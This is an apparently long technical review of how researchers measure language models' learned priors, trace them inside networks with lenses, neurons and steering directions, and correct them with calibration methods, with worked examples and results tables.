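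In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations. They asked about every pair in both orders and used a regression to estimate how well frequency, position and true size each predicted the answers. They also trained small models on text that mentioned all countries about equally often. These models had a much weaker early preference for frequent names, which is evidence that uneven frequencies had caused it. In models trained on ordinary text, the preference faded during training but never disappeared. OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the same stages, relying on frequency, then position, then true size, although some stages were missing for some tasks and model sizes.

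### Withholding the input

A more direct method is to remove the part of the prompt that should decide the answer. For the cipher, a researcher would keep the instructions and the worked example, leave out "jogjefm", and read the probabilities the model gives to "infidel" and "infield". Variants use a content-free input such as "N/A", or have the model guess first, as researchers did with Llama 3.

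This works best with open models, because researchers can compute the probability of any string. With a model that returns only text, they have to ask many times and count the answers. Suppose "infield" has a probability of 0.002 and "infidel" 0.0002. The ratio is still ten to one, as in the earlier example, but 100 calls would most likely produce neither word.

Leaving out the input can change the answer. A chat model may respond that there is nothing to decode, and its probabilities then apply to a different situation from the one being studied. Similarly, in the tests with missing pictures, GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that there was no picture. The prior that researchers measure this way may therefore differ from the one that influences answers when the input is present.

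### Asking for random draws

If a prompt asks for random numbers with stated probabilities, any systematic departure from those probabilities shows a preference. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (*Flipping Against All Odds*, 2025) told four models to write 0 or 1 and stated how probable each digit should be. They tested 101 probabilities, with 100 separate calls for each.

When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama 3.1 70B wrote too many 1s, and its frequencies were off by 25 percentage points on average. The best wording stated both probabilities and reduced the error to 12 points. Chance alone would produce an error of about 3 points with this many draws. The wording that was worst for Llama was the best for DeepSeek-V3, another open model. The measured preference therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so testing a single wording can mislead. Longer reasoning did not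 reliably reduce the error.

Llama's draws also seem to come more from a habit of writing certain digits than from a belief about coins, and they don't show what it has learned about probability. When an ordinary program generated a list of 0s and 1s, Llama was good at judging which probability the program had used. When Xiao and colleagues had it accept or reject numbers that a program had drawn, its average error over four wordings fell from 20 points to 6.

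Asking for one number per call shows a model's preferences better than asking for many at once, because a list can hide them. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for whole numbers from 0 to 99, all equally likely. Separate calls strongly favoured some numbers. A long list in one answer was more even overall, but each number depended on earlier ones. The instruction-tuned version had additional biases, so draws from a chat model also reflect its post-training.

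### Iterated in-context learning

Psychologists have long measured people's priors by passing answers along a chain, so that one person's answer determines what the next person sees. Zhu and Griffiths adapted this method to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). To find its prior for men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a new prediction from that age. No training took place, and each call included only the latest age.

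The age gives the model little information, so the influence of the first age soon fades, while the prior affects every prediction. If the model draws its answers according to Bayes' rule, the predictions eventually follow its prior exactly.

For example, suppose a model's prior is 0.8 for hypothesis A and 0.2 for hypothesis B. The data can be a or b, and they match the true hypothesis with probability 0.7. After seeing a, the model gives A a score of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and B a score of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so it draws A with probability 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.903. After seeing b, the scores are 0.24 and 0.14, so it draws A with probability 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.632.

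The program now generates data from whichever hypothesis the model drew. The probability that the next draw is A is

- after A: 0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 = 0.822
- after B: 0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.713

If a share s of many such chains is at A, the share stays the same from one round to the next when

s = 0.822 × s + 0.713 × (1 − s)

The solution is s = 0.713 / 0.891 = 0.8, which is the prior. Of the chains that start at B, 71.3% are at A after one round, 79.1% after two and 79.9% after three.

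The general proof is short. If a hypothesis h is drawn from the prior p(h) and the program then draws data d from p(d | h), the pair has probability p(h) × p(d | h), which equals p(d) × p(h | d) by Bayes' rule. Replacing h with a new draw from p(h | d) therefore leaves the probability of every pair unchanged, so the new hypothesis also follows p(h). As long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it approaches this distribution from every starting point. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

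Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. They set the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, to 1 to sample from the model's unaltered probabilities. For lifespans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths, cake baking times and the reigns of pharaohs, the most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. The clearest difference was in the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate. GPT-4's distribution was more realistic. They made all these comparisons by eye because the human data existed only as published graphs.

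GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Most of the chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as they do when people make the predictions.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a recovered prior predicts new answers. They had GPT-4 judge how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, given the results for two samples of DNA, and compared its judgements with those of a Bayesian model that used the recovered prior. The correlation was 0.86 for proteins that switch a gene on and 0.79 for those that switch it off. A uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, gave 0.85 and 0.72, and its average error for proteins that switch a gene off was slightly smaller than the recovered prior's. This is only weak support for the method, since the uniform prior did almost as well.

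The method can also get answers that a model tends not to give when asked directly. It produced median dates from GPT-4 of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates describe a preference that the model learned in training by 2024 and have little value as forecasts.

### When the chain settles somewhere else

The proof requires the model to draw its answers at random from the posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, object that models may choose deterministically, even at a temperature of 1. In the small case, a model that always picks the likelier hypothesis would choose A after seeing either a (where A's posterior probability is 0.903) or b (where it is 0.632). Every chain would reach A in the first round and stay there, so the method would give A a prior of 100% when the true value is 80%.

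Cui and Yu analyse a different deterministic rule, maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and picks whatever fits the data best. After three heads in ten flips, a model following this rule predicts 30 heads in a hundred. The chain drifts until it produces ten heads or ten tails, after which it can never leave that state. If it starts from three heads in ten, it ends at all heads 30% of the time and all tails 70%. This resembles the pattern Zhu and Griffiths found, although the rule contains no prior.

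Under this rule, the end of the chain depends on its start, so Cui and Yu varied the start. GPT-4o mini behaved as expected under the rule. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from any start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled at low values. GPT-4o always ended at 100% heads, the only value where it could get stuck, because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu did not test the older GPT-4, so its coin-flip result is doubtful but not refuted. On lifespans, all the models they tested settled on the same distribution from any start.

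Varying a chain's starting point can expose a fault but cannot prove that the chain is sound. The model that always picks A ends at A from any start. A model that gave one fixed lifespan for each age would also settle on a single distribution, which might not be its prior. A useful second test would be to repeat the same prompt and check how much the answers vary. The instruction-tuned model that gave the same answer in over 94% of calls would probably fail this test.

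Other departures from the assumptions shift the result too. These are the end points for the small case, where the true prior for A is 80%:

| How the model answers | Share of chains that end at A |
|---|---|
| Draws from the posterior, as the proof assumes | 80% |
| Draws at a temperature of 0.5 | 91% |
| Always picks the likelier hypothesis | 100% |
| Ignores the prior and picks the better fit | 50% |
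| Gives its prior a weight of 0.4 | 64% |
| Assumes that data match the truth 90% of the time, not 70% | 69% |

The 64% figure may be the most useful of the distorted figures. Kawada and Kellis found prior weights well below 1, and for such a model the chain measures how strong the prior is when evidence is present, which matters more for predicting errors. The distortion in the 69% figure is harder to notice, because the researcher decides how the program generates data but cannot see what the model assumes about that process.

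Choi and colleagues show that a chain settles on a single distribution even if the model's answers to different questions contradict each other, as long as every possible answer has some probability. In that case the distribution is a compromise between the answers and may not match any consistent set of beliefs, so a chain that settles is not evidence that the model has one consistent prior.

### Whether a model uses the prior it states

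A simpler method is to ask the model for its prior. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) did this for medical predictions made with a linear formula, where each feature of a patient, such as age, has a weight that sets how strongly it affects the prediction. They asked models for a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and repeated this with 100 versions of the task description.

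Researchers tested which prior GPT-3.5 Turbo actually used by giving it invented patients, with no labelled examples, and asking it to make predictions using a linear formula. They then calculated which weights would have produced those predictions. To measure how far these weights were from the stated ones, they used the energy statistic, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1.

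| Task | Distance between stated and used prior |
|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.38 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions often put weights close to zero on features that it had described as important. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had the knowledge but could not apply it while predicting. Their other results support this, because ordinary statistical models that started from the stated priors needed fewer labelled patients. But a model that is bad at arithmetic might also give every patient nearly the same prediction, which would look like weights near zero.

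Newer models are more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of up to 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. If a model acts on one belief about each case, a single number per case should be enough to predict all its answers.

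This worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases, the inferred belief correctly predicted which would get the higher answer 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power in the best models and much less in weak ones. Weaker models also changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

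These beliefs are posteriors, because the models had already read the case. The study shows that a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions, but it didn't test whether a model can state the preferences it had before reading. The stated probabilities also varied between runs. In two models, about half of the variation within a case came from differences in the chain of thought the model wrote before answering, so measuring even a posterior takes more than one answer.

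### What it takes to attribute an error to the prior

A measured prior predicts which wrong answer a model should give. To show that the prior caused an error, researchers also need test items that differ in how common the answer is and in as little else as possible. Matching the items on length and number of tokens helps, but careful matching can still fail. Nik Khah changed one word in sentences from novels, for example "house" to "cottage", and the model assigned the original a higher probability in over 90% of pairs. The model was probably responding to how well the author's word suited the sentence rather than to having seen the original in training, because the difference was about the same whether the original had appeared there once or a hundred times.

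A better comparison keeps the text the same and changes the model. Nik Khah gave the same sentences to OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose training data contained different numbers of copies of them. The difference in copies explained less than 1% of the variation in how much more probable a sentence was under one model than under the other. The equivalent test for priors would be to give the same question to two models that favour different answers, and check whether each makes the mistake its prior predicts.

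The model must also be able to do the task when the answer is common. Gemini 1.0 got every cipher wrong, so its failures on rare words are not evidence of a prior.

Finally, the errors must match the predicted answer more often than they would by chance, and researchers should name that answer before the test. When a question has three wrong options, as in *CounterCount*, evenly spread errors would match the predicted answer a third of the time. Open-ended questions have no such obvious baseline. For "infidel", a researcher could list similar-looking words in advance, measure each one's probability without showing the model the coded message, and check whether the model's errors tend to be the most probable words.

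The cipher test in which GPT-4 turned "chanted" into "changed" nearly meets all these conditions, because the researchers knew the likely mistake in advance. The single "infield" error does not, because nobody had predicted it.

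## Where the prior acts inside the network

When a model guesses without seeing the input, researchers learn which answers it favours, but not which parts of the network bring that preference into its answers when it does see the input. They can look for those parts by reading the model's internal vectors, which can reveal what information the vectors contain. But they have to change the vectors to find out whether the answer depends on that information.

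### Comparing each layer with the prior

Zhang and colleagues looked for the prior in each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers. For the cipher task, they took 10,000 seven-letter English words that split into two tokens and used only the first token of each word, such as "inf" for "infidel".

They first measured the prior. They gave the model a prompt close to the usual one, but asked it to guess the answer before it had seen any coded text, and didn't hint that the answer would be an English word. They then recorded every token's score at the point where the answer would begin, and this ranked the tokens from most to least expected.

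Then they asked the 10,000 real questions. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the point where the answer begins, which gave a second ranking of the same tokens. They calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For each layer, they counted how many of the 10,000 questions had a positive and statistically significant correlation.

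In most layers, either nearly all the questions passed this test or almost none did, and counting and acronyms gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some layers do not mainly encode the prior, so it might be possible to separate the prior from the model's knowledge of the right answer.

The pattern may look sharper than it is. With 10,000 items in a ranking, a correlation of 0.02 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the correlation rose gradually from 0 to 0.1 over several layers, the share of significant questions would still jump from almost none to nearly all. The questions also share the same instructions and worked example. If a layer's vector depends mostly on that shared text, the lens will produce almost the same ranking for every question, so the questions will all pass or fail the significance test together.

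A correlation over thousands of tokens is also weak evidence about the cause of any one error. If a layer ranked every token exactly as the prior does, except that it moved "inf" from last place to first, the correlation would still be above 0.99, but the model would start the word correctly. Another layer could have no correlation with the prior and still cause the error by raising "in" just above "inf". All layers add to the same residual stream, so a layer may also match the prior only because an earlier layer added the prior to the stream.

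The logit lens can introduce errors, because middle layers may store information in a form that the final matrix can't decode correctly. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, therefore used a trained lens that learns a correction for each layer. They tested four models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, on passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions in the first layer and about a third in the last. About 80% of those first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. Llama 3 8B showed a similar trend.

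This fits the Bayesian account well, since the early layers have incorporated little context and frequency is the best remaining guide. However, a lens trained to match the final predictions would also favor frequent tokens if the early vectors contained little information about those predictions. Gupta and colleagues checked the lens separately and concluded that their results reflect what the early layers contain.

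Pythia 6.9B also favored one answer label over the other when it classified the sentiment of a text. "Positive" and "negative" both reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, but "positive" ranked higher on average until the last layer.

To test for a causal effect, researchers copied the vector from a sentiment question into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. When they did it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", although neither was an option. The vector at that depth therefore already determines the set of candidate answers. The experiment does not show where the preference for "positive" comes from.

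### Parts of the network that favour frequent tokens

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that push predictions towards how often each token occurs in the training text. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward layer, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. They studied the last layer of Pythia 410M, a small model whose training text is public, so they could count the token frequencies. When the model was less certain, its predictions were closer to those frequencies.

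They defined the frequency direction as a list of numbers, one for each token:

vᵢ = log pᵢ − average of log p over all tokens

Here pᵢ is the frequency of token i. Suppose there are only three tokens, with frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%. The direction is (1.07, −0.19, −0.88). If the three logits start out equal, adding the direction once gives the tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Adding it twice gives 91%, 7% and 2%, which exaggerates the preference for the most common token.

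Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that act along this direction by fixing each neuron at its average activity and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement with the logits' component along the frequency direction restored to its original value. If most of the change disappeared, the neuron had worked mainly by making common tokens more or less probable. They found such neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small.

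One of these neurons unexpectedly lowered the scores of common tokens, and this brought the predictions closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. In the three-token example, a model that gives the common token 91% has to subtract the frequency direction to get back to 70%. A neuron connected with token frequency can therefore reduce the bias, and switching it off could make the bias worse.

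Later work found a related mechanism in Llama 3 8B. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the few dimensions of the last layer's vector that have extreme values for most inputs. Llama 3 8B has 12 such dimensions out of 4,096. The researchers set some dimensions to zero and had the model predict the next token after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages.

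| Dimensions of Llama 3 8B's last layer | Accuracy | Different tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.2% | 8,034 |
| All except the 12 extreme ones | 41.8% | 12,030 |
| Only the 12 extreme ones | 1.2% | 150 |

Setting 12 random dimensions to zero made almost no difference. With only the extreme dimensions left, the model mostly predicted commas, opening brackets, "and" and "in" (the token with a space before it, not the one that begins "infield"). Five of the eight models tested behaved this way, but Gemma, OPT and StableLM did not.

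The drop of 7.4 points shows that a preference for common tokens helps with ordinary text, and the preference may also be hard to train away. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), the average internal state of a small network translated into frequent tokens such as "and" and "the". When researchers gave the network a separate set of adjustable scores that could have stored this preference, most of it stayed in the internal state.

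### A direction that selects context or memory

Remembered facts are another kind of prior, besides frequency. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single switch between following the prompt and following memory. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and asked for the capital of France. They instructed the model either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. They fine-tuned the model on this task and counted an item as correct only if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second.

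The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so any difference between their internal vectors comes from it. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from one prompt to the other was enough to switch the answer. "London" became probable only after layer 24, so the model seems to select which source to use about halfway through the network and retrieve the answer later. This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that a proposed number takes effect late in the same model.

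Minder and colleagues then trained a vector u, of length 1, so that swapping the part of layer 16's vector that lies along u would flip the answer. To steer the model, they replaced that part with a fixed amount:

new vector = h − (u · h) u + c u

Here h is the original vector and u · h is how far it extends along u. The subtraction removes the part of h along u, and the last term replaces it with c times u. In the experiments, c was 6 for the prompt's answer and −6 for the remembered one. With no instruction in the prompt, steering got both answers right for 83% of items, compared with 95% for written instructions. Steering along the same direction reached 73% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning probably did not create the direction.

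Other researchers have since found that the switch is less even than these figures suggest. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it on passages with substituted answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of remembered answers from 33.7% to 53.5%, but the share of answers from the passage only from 49.4% to 52.3%. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the share of answers from the passage from 52.6% to 60.7%.

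Some individual neurons also slightly affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is while barely changing the order of its candidate answers. They fixed these neurons at their average activity in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and gave it false statements to complete. This switched 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor memory to the prompt's answer. Only 0.4% of the remembered answers switched to it, compared with 0.2% when the researchers fixed random neurons.

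### Using both directions on counting and acronyms

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce Llama 3's reliance on its prior using the context direction and the frequency direction. For the context direction, they followed Minder and colleagues' method at layer 16. For the frequency direction, they estimated token frequencies from a sample of C4 and intervened in the last layer.

| Llama 3 8B | Counting | Acronyms |
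|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| Steered towards the context | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Frequency direction removed | 19.8% | 6.7% |

The paper describes both techniques as failures, and an added instruction and fine-tuning worked much better. But removing the frequency direction raised counting accuracy by 8.3 points. The unchanged model's score has a margin of error of 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain if the tests were the same size. The drop on acronyms is also too large to be chance.

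The difference may arise because overall frequency is closer to the relevant prior in counting than in acronyms. In counting, the model prefers numbers that are frequent in ordinary text. In acronyms, it prefers familiar words, such as "COMPOSE", to other strings of capital letters, and a direction that mainly separates very common tokens from rare ones may not capture that preference. The strength of the intervention could also matter. The listed scaling factor was −10, which may have pushed the model towards rare tokens instead of just removing its preference for common ones.

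The context direction may have failed because it selects between two available answers, such as "London" in the prompt and "Paris" in memory. When Llama 3 has to count 29 letters, the number 29 is not in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. If the model's estimate of the length is vague, paying more attention to the context will not make it more precise. In Bayesian terms, the direction changes which source the model uses but does not improve its estimate of how well each answer fits.

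Minder and colleagues noticed this limit in their arithmetic tests. The models followed a false statement better when it gave the whole answer, such as "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only a step, such as "5 + 1 = 8". With acronyms, steering towards the context might even make the model copy whole words from the list instead of taking their first letters, although this is only a guess.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two faults that earlier research found inside models that ignored a supplied text. In one, attention does not stay on the text while the model answers. In the other, the feed-forward layers overwrite information from the text with remembered information. Either fault could occur even when the model's switch is set to "context".

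A direction learned from factual conflicts can transfer to some other tasks. Lou and colleagues learned their own direction from simple conflicts and applied it to questions about retrieved documents, long conversations and written rules. It helped models from four families use information from the prompt better. The direction may have transferred because the prompts in these tasks state the information or rule that the model needs. Lou and colleagues did not test it on counting letters or forming acronyms.

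Even a change of framing can make a direction unreliable. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned a direction from conflicts in which the information came from an AI agent's stored notes. The same direction shifted answers the wrong way when the conflicting information came directly from the prompt.

One direction may also be too few to represent how a model combines the prompt with its memory. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) included cases where the two sources agreed or where each supplied part of the answer. A single direction could not separate these cases, because an answer can rely more on one source without relying less on the other. Two directions, one for each source, captured the differences on four sets of questions. Adjusting both reduced the number of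 answers with invented content from 243 to 193 out of 450, as judged by another language model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the prior in a way too complex for linear methods such as steering to correct its influence. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they tested two directions that other researchers had defined for different purposes. A fairer test would use a direction learned from the tasks themselves, for example by comparing the model's vectors when it guesses a count with its vectors when it has seen the letters.

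### Why probes failed on unseen answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to read the right answers from Llama 3's internal vectors with a probe, a small network trained to predict an answer from a vector. One version chose from a fixed list of answers. Another fed its output into Llama 3's final matrix, so in principle it could produce any token.

The probes did well with a random split of the questions into training and test sets. With a stratified split, in which no test answer appears in training, their accuracy started at chance and fell to 0% as training continued.

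With a random split, lists of 43 letters appear in both the training and test sets. If their vectors differ somehow from those for other lengths, the probe can learn to match them to the answer 43, even if Llama 3 never computed the count.

With a stratified split, 43 is never the right answer during training. Standard training changes the logit of each possible answer j in proportion to

(1 if j is correct, otherwise 0) − P(j)

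P(j) is the probability the probe currently gives that answer. For 43, the first term is always 0, so every training example lowers the logit for 43. The longer the probe trains, the less likely it is to answer 43, which explains how its accuracy could fall below chance. The version that used Llama 3's final matrix was more likely to produce new answers, but training still rewarded it only for answers it had seen.

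Neither the 0% nor the high score on the random split is therefore good evidence of whether Llama 3 has the information. Fine-tuning did succeed on the stratified split, which is stronger evidence that the model already had much of what it needed. Kawada and Kellis's last-digit classifier avoided the problem because it had only two possible answers, and its training included both.

### When a model describes its own internal vectors

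Another method, called Patchscopes, uses the language model to put a vector's contents into words. For example, a researcher gives the model the phrase "Here is a purple broccoli" and copies the vector for "broccoli". The researcher then asks the model "The color of x is green or purple?" and replaces the vector for x with the copied one. If the copied vector contains the unusual colour, the model should answer "purple".

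In *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), Gong and colleagues found that models often answer "green". They chose objects from an image collection and used a sample of web text to find the two colours that occur most often with each one. The phrase always gave the object its second most common colour. When models had a clear colour preference for an object, they named the colour in the phrase 18.84% less often, on average, than when they had none, with decreases ranging from 11.84% to 28.47%.

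The imbalance in the text explains part of these preferences. In Llama 3.2 1B, the odds of a clear preference were about nine times as high when the gap between the two colours' frequencies was one standard deviation larger. But the gap predicted only modestly well which objects the model would have a clear preference for, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

"Green" may not always be a false description of the vector. The vector for "broccoli" represents both the vegetable, which suggests green, and the colour given in the phrase. When the model answers "green", it may be using the vector but giving the vegetable more weight than the stated colour.

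This matters for other research on internal vectors, because Minder and colleagues used a form of Patchscopes to choose which layers to study. Their steering results are more reliable than their choice of layers, since they judged steering by the model's actual answers.

To correct the descriptions, Gong and colleagues ask the same question a second time with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the copied vector. They then combine the two sets of logits:

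corrected logits = (1 + α) × logits with the vector − α × logits with the word

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "green" leads "purple" by 2 with the copied vector and by 5 with the ordinary word. If α is 1, the corrected lead is 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, so "purple" wins. These are the shares of answers that gave the colour in the phrase, for objects with a clear colour preference:

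| Model | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 73% |

The gains are large, but the less common colour was always the right answer in this test. A method that pushed the model away from its prior would also have scored well, without reading the vector any more accurately. Adding phrases about green broccoli would show whether the correction makes the model wrong about objects in their usual colours.

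## Correcting for preferences among labels, option letters and scores

When a task allows only a few answers, such as "positive" and "negative", researchers can correct for the prior without finding it inside the network. They measure how strongly the model favours each answer when the input contains nothing to judge, then remove that preference from its real answers. They call this calibration, though in machine learning the word more often means matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy.

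### Preferences among labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few labelled examples followed by a new item to label. They found that it favoured three kinds of label:

- **Common words.** In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the more common a label's name was in ordinary text, the more often the model tended to choose it (a correlation of 0.67).
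- **Labels that are frequent in the examples.** When the smallest GPT-3 model completed factual statements after four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples. Only 24.7% should have.
- **Recent labels.** After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the same model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

The last two preferences come from the prompt as well as from training, but the model has them before it reads the new item, so they act as a prior. With one pair of examples, reversing their order cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, about chance.

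The three preferences usually combine into a simple shift of all the model's answers towards one label. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, but it was right 94% of the time when Zhao and colleagues counted a review as positive only above a probability of 68%, instead of the usual 50%. Finding the right cut-off this way requires labelled reviews, which people who rely on a handful of examples usually lack.

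### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues estimate the correction without labelled data. In Bayes' rule, the preference to remove is the prior, which here is P(label | prompt). To estimate it, they keep the instructions and examples, put a content-free input such as "N/A" in place of the review, and read the label probabilities. A neutral model would split them evenly, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A":

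corrected P(label) ∝ P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a review. Dividing each review probability by the "N/A" probability for the same label gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333. Dividing these by their total, 2.190, gives corrected probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61, so the predicted label changes from "positive" to "negative".

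With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 70%. The correction never changes which of two reviews the model rates as more positive, so it cannot help a model that can't tell good reviews from bad ones.

These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model before and after the correction:

| Task | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43.9% → 73.9% | 61.0% → 85.9% |
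| Encyclopedia topics | 22.0% → 59.7% | 84.6% → 86.9% |
| Types of question | 47.4% → 57.4% | 60.2% → 69.7% |
| Film reviews | 71.6% → 75.8% | 93.6% → 94.3% |
| Whether one text implies another | 57.8% → 57.8% | 58.7% → 60.4% |

On film reviews, the correction added less than a point because four examples had already raised accuracy so much. The choice of content-free input also matters. In a separate test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

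### Other ways to measure the preference

Contextual calibration suits a fixed list of labels, but in many multiple-choice tests the answers change with every question, and some are much rarer phrases than others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose among a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but it is a rare phrase, and the model assigns much of the probability for the right idea to "bathtub", which is not an option.

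They score each answer by how much the question raises its probability, a quantity known as pointwise mutual information:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | short phrase typical of the task)

For "The bar closed because", the short phrase is "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", but the score reversed the order. If the second term is a good estimate of the answer's prior, then by Bayes' rule the score equals log P(question | answer) − log P(question). Since log P(question) is the same for every option, the score ranks the options by likelihood alone, without the prior.

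The score raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of science questions. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the right answers in ARC Easy, such as a textbook account of how clouds form, so a preference for familiar text had been helping the model answer correctly.

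*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that the subject matter of a task can also favour a label. The open model GPT-J had no preference when asked whether random English words were hateful or neutral. But when the random words came from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" 95% and "neutral" 5%, although the two labels were about equally common in the collection.

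Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore replaces "N/A" with random words from the texts to be labelled and averages over 20 such strings. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and weights all labels equally. On three sets of tweets, with eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with the new method. With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9, while the new method raised it to 65.9. Across all tasks, Fei and colleagues report average gains of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3.

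Random words from hateful tweets still carry some content, since some of them are insults. The method treats words that are common throughout the collection as no evidence for either label. This is reasonable when neutral tweets contain much the same words as hateful ones, as they do in tests built from hard cases.

Batch calibration needs no artificial input at all. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the model's scores for each label over the real items and subtract that average from each item's score. About ten unlabelled items were enough for a good estimate. They compared the methods on 13 tasks, with one example in the prompt for Google's PaLM 2 models:

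| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Contextual calibration made the smaller model worse, mainly on tasks that compare two texts. In one of these, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both texts, they are identical, so the model favors the answer that they match. The correction then penalizes that answer on every real item, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. Using random words instead of "N/A" did not solve the problem, perhaps because the model finds accidental connections between them.

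*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that, for two labels, all these methods amount to answering "positive" when the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" are above a cutoff c. The methods differ in how they set c.

| Method | Source of the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | The log-odds for "N/A" or a similar placeholder |
| Pointwise mutual information | The log-odds after a short phrase typical of the task |
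| Domain-context calibration | The log-odds for random words from the task's texts |
| Batch calibration | The average log-odds over the real items |

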